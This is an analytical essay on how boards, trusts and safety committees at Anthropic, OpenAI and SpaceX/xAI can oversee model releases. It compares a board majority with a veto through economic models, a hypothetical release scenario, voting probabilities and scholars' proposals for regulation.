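In Aghion and Tirole's "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations", a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects, some of them disastrous, so neither wants to pick one blindly. The boss learns which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate does with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite, and she accepts it because on average it is better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although the boss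 always has the formal right to decide.

Part-time directors and trustees correspond to a boss with a low *E*. Suppose the directors learn enough to judge a model for themselves in 20% of cases, and the executives do in 90%. The directors then have real authority in 20% of cases. The executives have it in the 72% where they know enough and the directors don't. In the other 8%, neither group knows enough to choose.

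Accepting the subordinate's advice makes sense in the model because bad advice does little harm on average. Bad advice about a dangerous AI model could do much more. Suppose a veto holder cannot interpret the tests and must decide whether to trust executives who say that a model is safe. If a harmful release would do 20 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, the holder should approve only if it is more than about 95% sure (20/21) that the executives are right. If its trust in them never changes, it will approve every model or refuse every model, so the veto will not separate dangerous models from safe ones.

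The two powers also give their holders different amounts of information. Executives who need a veto holder's approval for a release must tell the holder about it, though they can still choose what to emphasise. Directors who can only intervene must first find out that there is something to stop, which OpenAI's directors failed to do before the launch of ChatGPT. But a board majority can order managers to report test results and dismiss those who hide them.

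The threat of dismissal can also make a chief executive more secretive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who can get advice from either the directors or an AI system. The AI makes the directors' advice less valuable, so the chief executive has less reason to share information with them. Companies respond by appointing less independent boards, which monitor less and dismiss fewer chief executives. Giving the directors their own AI solves only part of the problem.

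This result is theoretical and concerns companies in general, but it may apply especially to AI developers, because their executives can use the most capable models before anyone else. It also suggests that a veto has an advantage, since a chief executive has less to fear from telling the truth to a body that can delay a product but cannot dismiss anyone.

### One release under three designs

Suppose a developer's evaluators, the staff who test models for dangerous abilities, find that a new model could help an amateur break into hospital networks. They tell the chief executive on Monday. A rival plans to release a similar model the following Monday, and the executives want to release their own that Friday.

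Under the first design, a trust elects four of the seven directors and has no veto. On Monday only the evaluators and executives know about the danger. The trustees receive the safety report on Tuesday because company policy is to send it to them before a release. They have no vote, but they can ask for the full test results and call the directors they elected. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic could refuse such a request if the effort would clearly be unreasonable and far exceed the benefit, a judgment that is easy to dispute when everyone is in a hurry.

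When the board meets on Thursday, the chief executive argues that hospitals will face the same danger on Monday whatever the company does. If the other three directors support the release, the trust's four directors can halt it only if they all vote to do so. The same four votes would also let them order more tests, put engineers to work on defences for hospitals, and dismiss a chief executive who disobeys.

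The executives can ask again once the rival has released its model. By then, waiting prevents less harm and loses the company more customers, and the directors have to consider the stockholders' losses. If one of the four directors who opposed the release changes sides, the board can approve it by four votes to three. The trustees could replace that director, but they would have to find a successor within days.

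Under the second design, founders and investors elect the whole board, but a separate five-member safety committee must approve every release. Executives must send the committee their case by Wednesday. On Thursday, three members can refuse approval, and the board cannot overrule them.

The executives can then add safeguards and apply again, or use the model inside the company. They can also give it to a few hundred companies and call that a test rather than a release, in which case the committee may need a court to decide whether its veto applies. The board can replace the head of the evaluation team or loosen the tests for the next model. When the rival releases its model, the committee can keep refusing, but it cannot order anyone to help the hospitals.

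The third design combines the trust's four directors with the safety committee. The executives again need the committee's approval, but they cannot expect the board to help them get around a refusal. The trust's directors can forbid the limited "test", protect the evaluators and pay for work on defences. To release the model after the rival does, the executives must win over three committee members and at least one of the trust's directors.

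To see how much the number of votes matters, suppose each trust-elected director or committee member has an 80% chance of voting to halt a dangerous model and a 20% chance of voting to halt a harmless one. Suppose also that their votes are independent and that the other three directors always support a release.

| Design | Chance of halting a dangerous model | Chance of halting a harmless model |
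|---|---|---|
| Trust elects four of seven directors | 41% | 0.2% |
| Committee of five must approve | 94% | 6% |
| Both | 97% | 6% |

The trust has only a 41% chance of stopping a dangerous model because its four directors must vote unanimously to halt the release. If it elected five of the seven directors, any four of them could halt the release, and the chance would rise to 74%. If the trust's four directors heard about the danger too late in half of cases, the 41% would fall to about 20%.

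Real votes are not independent, because people who read the same misleading summary tend to make the same mistake. A second body therefore adds less protection than the table suggests, particularly if the two bodies share members or each assumes the other has checked the tests.

None of these designs stops the rival. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two developers have mission bodies, other companies will quickly take the profitable opportunities those developers give up, and society will gain little. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A halt can still be worthwhile if the rival's model has better safeguards, or if a few weeks is enough to warn the hospitals.

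Pressure to match rivals can also lead a developer to change its safety rules before any particular model is ready. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report on Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic had previously paused work on models it could classify as dangerous, but it said it would no longer pause if a competitor released a comparable or better model. By the end of that month, the Trust's directors held only three of the six occupied board seats, and the Trust had no veto over the policy. A veto would have let the trustees insist on keeping the old rule or ask for something in return for changing it.

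### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX

The table assumes that every seat is filled and that no unpublished agreement changes the result.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX, which owns xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Executives, unless a board majority halts it. The Trust's four directors are enough. | The chief executive, unless the Foundation's safety committee or the company's board halts it | Executives, unless a board majority halts it. Musk can replace that majority. |
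| Change of safety policy | Executives or a board majority. The Trust has no veto. | Executives or the company's board. The safety committee can demand stricter measures. | Executives or a board majority, which Musk can replace |
| Dismissal of the chief executive | A board majority, unless the charter or bylaws require more | Six of the eight non-employee directors. The Foundation can also replace the directors. | Musk |
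| Sale of the company | The board and the founders must both agree | The Foundation must agree, as well as the board and stockholders | The board and stockholders. Musk has 82% of the votes. |
| Change of the charter | The board proposes and the founders approve. The Trust votes separately on changes that would harm its rights. | The board proposes and stockholders approve. The Foundation can veto changes to the mission or to its own rights. | The board proposes. Musk's votes decide. |

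Anthropic's Trust relies mainly on its board majority. It also has a few blocking rights, but they mostly protect its power to elect directors and do not cover model releases. OpenAI's Foundation has both a majority and a veto, although most of its own directors also sit on the board it is supposed to check. Musk has both powers at SpaceX, where no mission body has a majority or a veto.

The first row is less certain for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that executives defer to the board on a release. The board can still intervene, but executives who do not need its approval may not tell the directors until it is too late.

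### Amoral drift

Legal scholars often ask whether any board structure can keep a company to a mission that costs it money. Many start from the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who in 2017 coined the term "amoral drift" for listed companies' tendency to abandon social commitments over time.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains how this can happen even when most shareholders care about the commitment. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to raise profits by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that one sale will not decide the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell. Directors who want to keep control expect such bids, so they pollute first to raise the share price and make a bid less attractive. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's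 view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

Anthropic and OpenAI are structured so that nobody can take control of either company just by buying ordinary shares. The Harvard chapter argues that they may have "solved for the wrong variable". It argues that the main threat comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own part of the company and also provide something it cannot do without.

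Employees who live on their salaries have reason to prefer a stable company, because a failed gamble could cost them their jobs. Those who own shares gain much more if a gamble succeeds, and skilled AI researchers can easily find other work if it fails. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter suggests that the directors who dismissed Sam Altman were too far from daily operations to predict how employees and Microsoft would react.

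This argument does not clearly favour either form of power, since employees can resign over a veto as well as a dismissal. But a three-month delay gives them less reason to resign than a leadership crisis does, because it threatens the value of their shares less and leaves their managers in place. That may be one reason OpenAI's safety committee has been able to delay models without open resistance.

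One option the chapter considers for weakening superstakeholders' incentives is to give employees more shares if their company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Someone would have to measure safety, and according to the chapter, an outside body such as Anthropic's Trust would be the most trustworthy judge. But these awards typically pay out after about three years, and the harm from a researcher's work might appear much later.

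A company could also raise money through unusual debt and pay people in cash instead of shares. Under one proposal, it would not have to repay its bonds if it met its social goals. Under another, low-interest debt would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's stake. Both depend on investors who will accept lower returns for the sake of the mission, and there may be too few to fund AI development. A board majority has one advantage here, because it can adopt a new pay plan or issue new debt, while a veto holder can only reject such plans.

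### The case for a majority

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that PBC status alone gives directors no incentive to put the public first, which is the main reason for letting a mission body choose them. Directors who owe their seats to trustees have some reason to take the mission seriously in every decision, including those too small or too unexpected to appear on a list of vetoes.

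A board majority is also harder to evade than a veto. Executives can try to avoid a veto over releases by calling a release a test, but a majority has authority over both. If the company's whole strategy becomes dangerous, the majority can replace the people who chose it, while a veto holder would have to block releases one at a time.

Critics doubt that the directors will use this power. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, whom Fried and Reiter quote, call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic" because they usually lack financial leverage or shareholders' support. According to the Harvard chapter, Anthropic's trustees are also unlikely to come to think like owners, as the directors of successful industrial foundations tend to, because the trustees serve one-year terms and two left early.

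It is also unclear who would make the trustees act. According to the Harvard chapter, stockholders who can enforce the Trust might sue trustees who damage the company, but would presumably not sue trustees who allow a profitable but unsafe strategy. OpenAI's Foundation answers to two attorneys general, but Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, has written that such officials are usually too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly.

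### The case for a veto

Fried and Reiter fear instead that mission bodies will do too much, because no pay plan can reward the people who run them for benefiting humanity. They think mission bodies have already done too much at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. OpenAI's directors tried to dismiss Altman, but he kept his job, and researchers with a reputation for caring about safety, including Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, eventually left to start competitors.

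This history gives some support to giving a mission body only the power to block releases, although Fried and Reiter do not use it to argue for vetoes and count OpenAI's vetoes among the company's risks to investors. The worst conflicts at both companies began when the mission body took the initiative, by dismissing a chief executive or announcing an end to sales in a disputed territory. A body that could only block releases would have had fewer ways to cause a crisis, and investors could more easily estimate what its power might cost them.

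Two companies are a small sample, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had motives other than the mission. It is also hard to know what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Fried and Reiter exclude Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey, which a trust controls on behalf of a school, because those mission bodies want profits much as investors do. The distinction is fair, but excluding them leaves even less evidence about how often mission bodies go wrong.

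A veto's strength also depends on who can change it. Regulators required the Foundation's veto over safety decisions, and OpenAI could ask them to relax it. Fried told Fortune that such a request "wouldn't surprise" him if the company's structure made it hard to list at a good valuation.

Fried and Reiter prefer the arrangement Anthropic had before its listing, when a large enough majority of stockholders could override the Trust. They expected this "kill switch" to restrain unreasonable directors without stopping reasonable ones, because stockholders would hesitate to use it if humanity were really in danger. But people would probably disagree about the danger at the time, and the stockholders would have billions of dollars at stake.

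### Why many scholars look to the law

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Tallarita (2023) drew five lessons and a warning from OpenAI's crisis. One lesson, quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), is that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives". Another is that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help for a time, but thinks catastrophic risks call for the kind of government control applied to nuclear weapons and dangerous germs.

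Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, reviews earlier technologies that could both improve lives and cause enormous harm, and gives outside regulation priority over companies' internal governance. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose a mission body that investors cannot remove, so regulators should not count on developers to create one voluntarily.

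Fan and Nguyen compare OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. The law would extend some oversight to companies whose founders would never create a mission body. The committee's strength would depend on who could appoint and remove its members. At SpaceX, for example, Musk could replace them unless the law also protected their seats.
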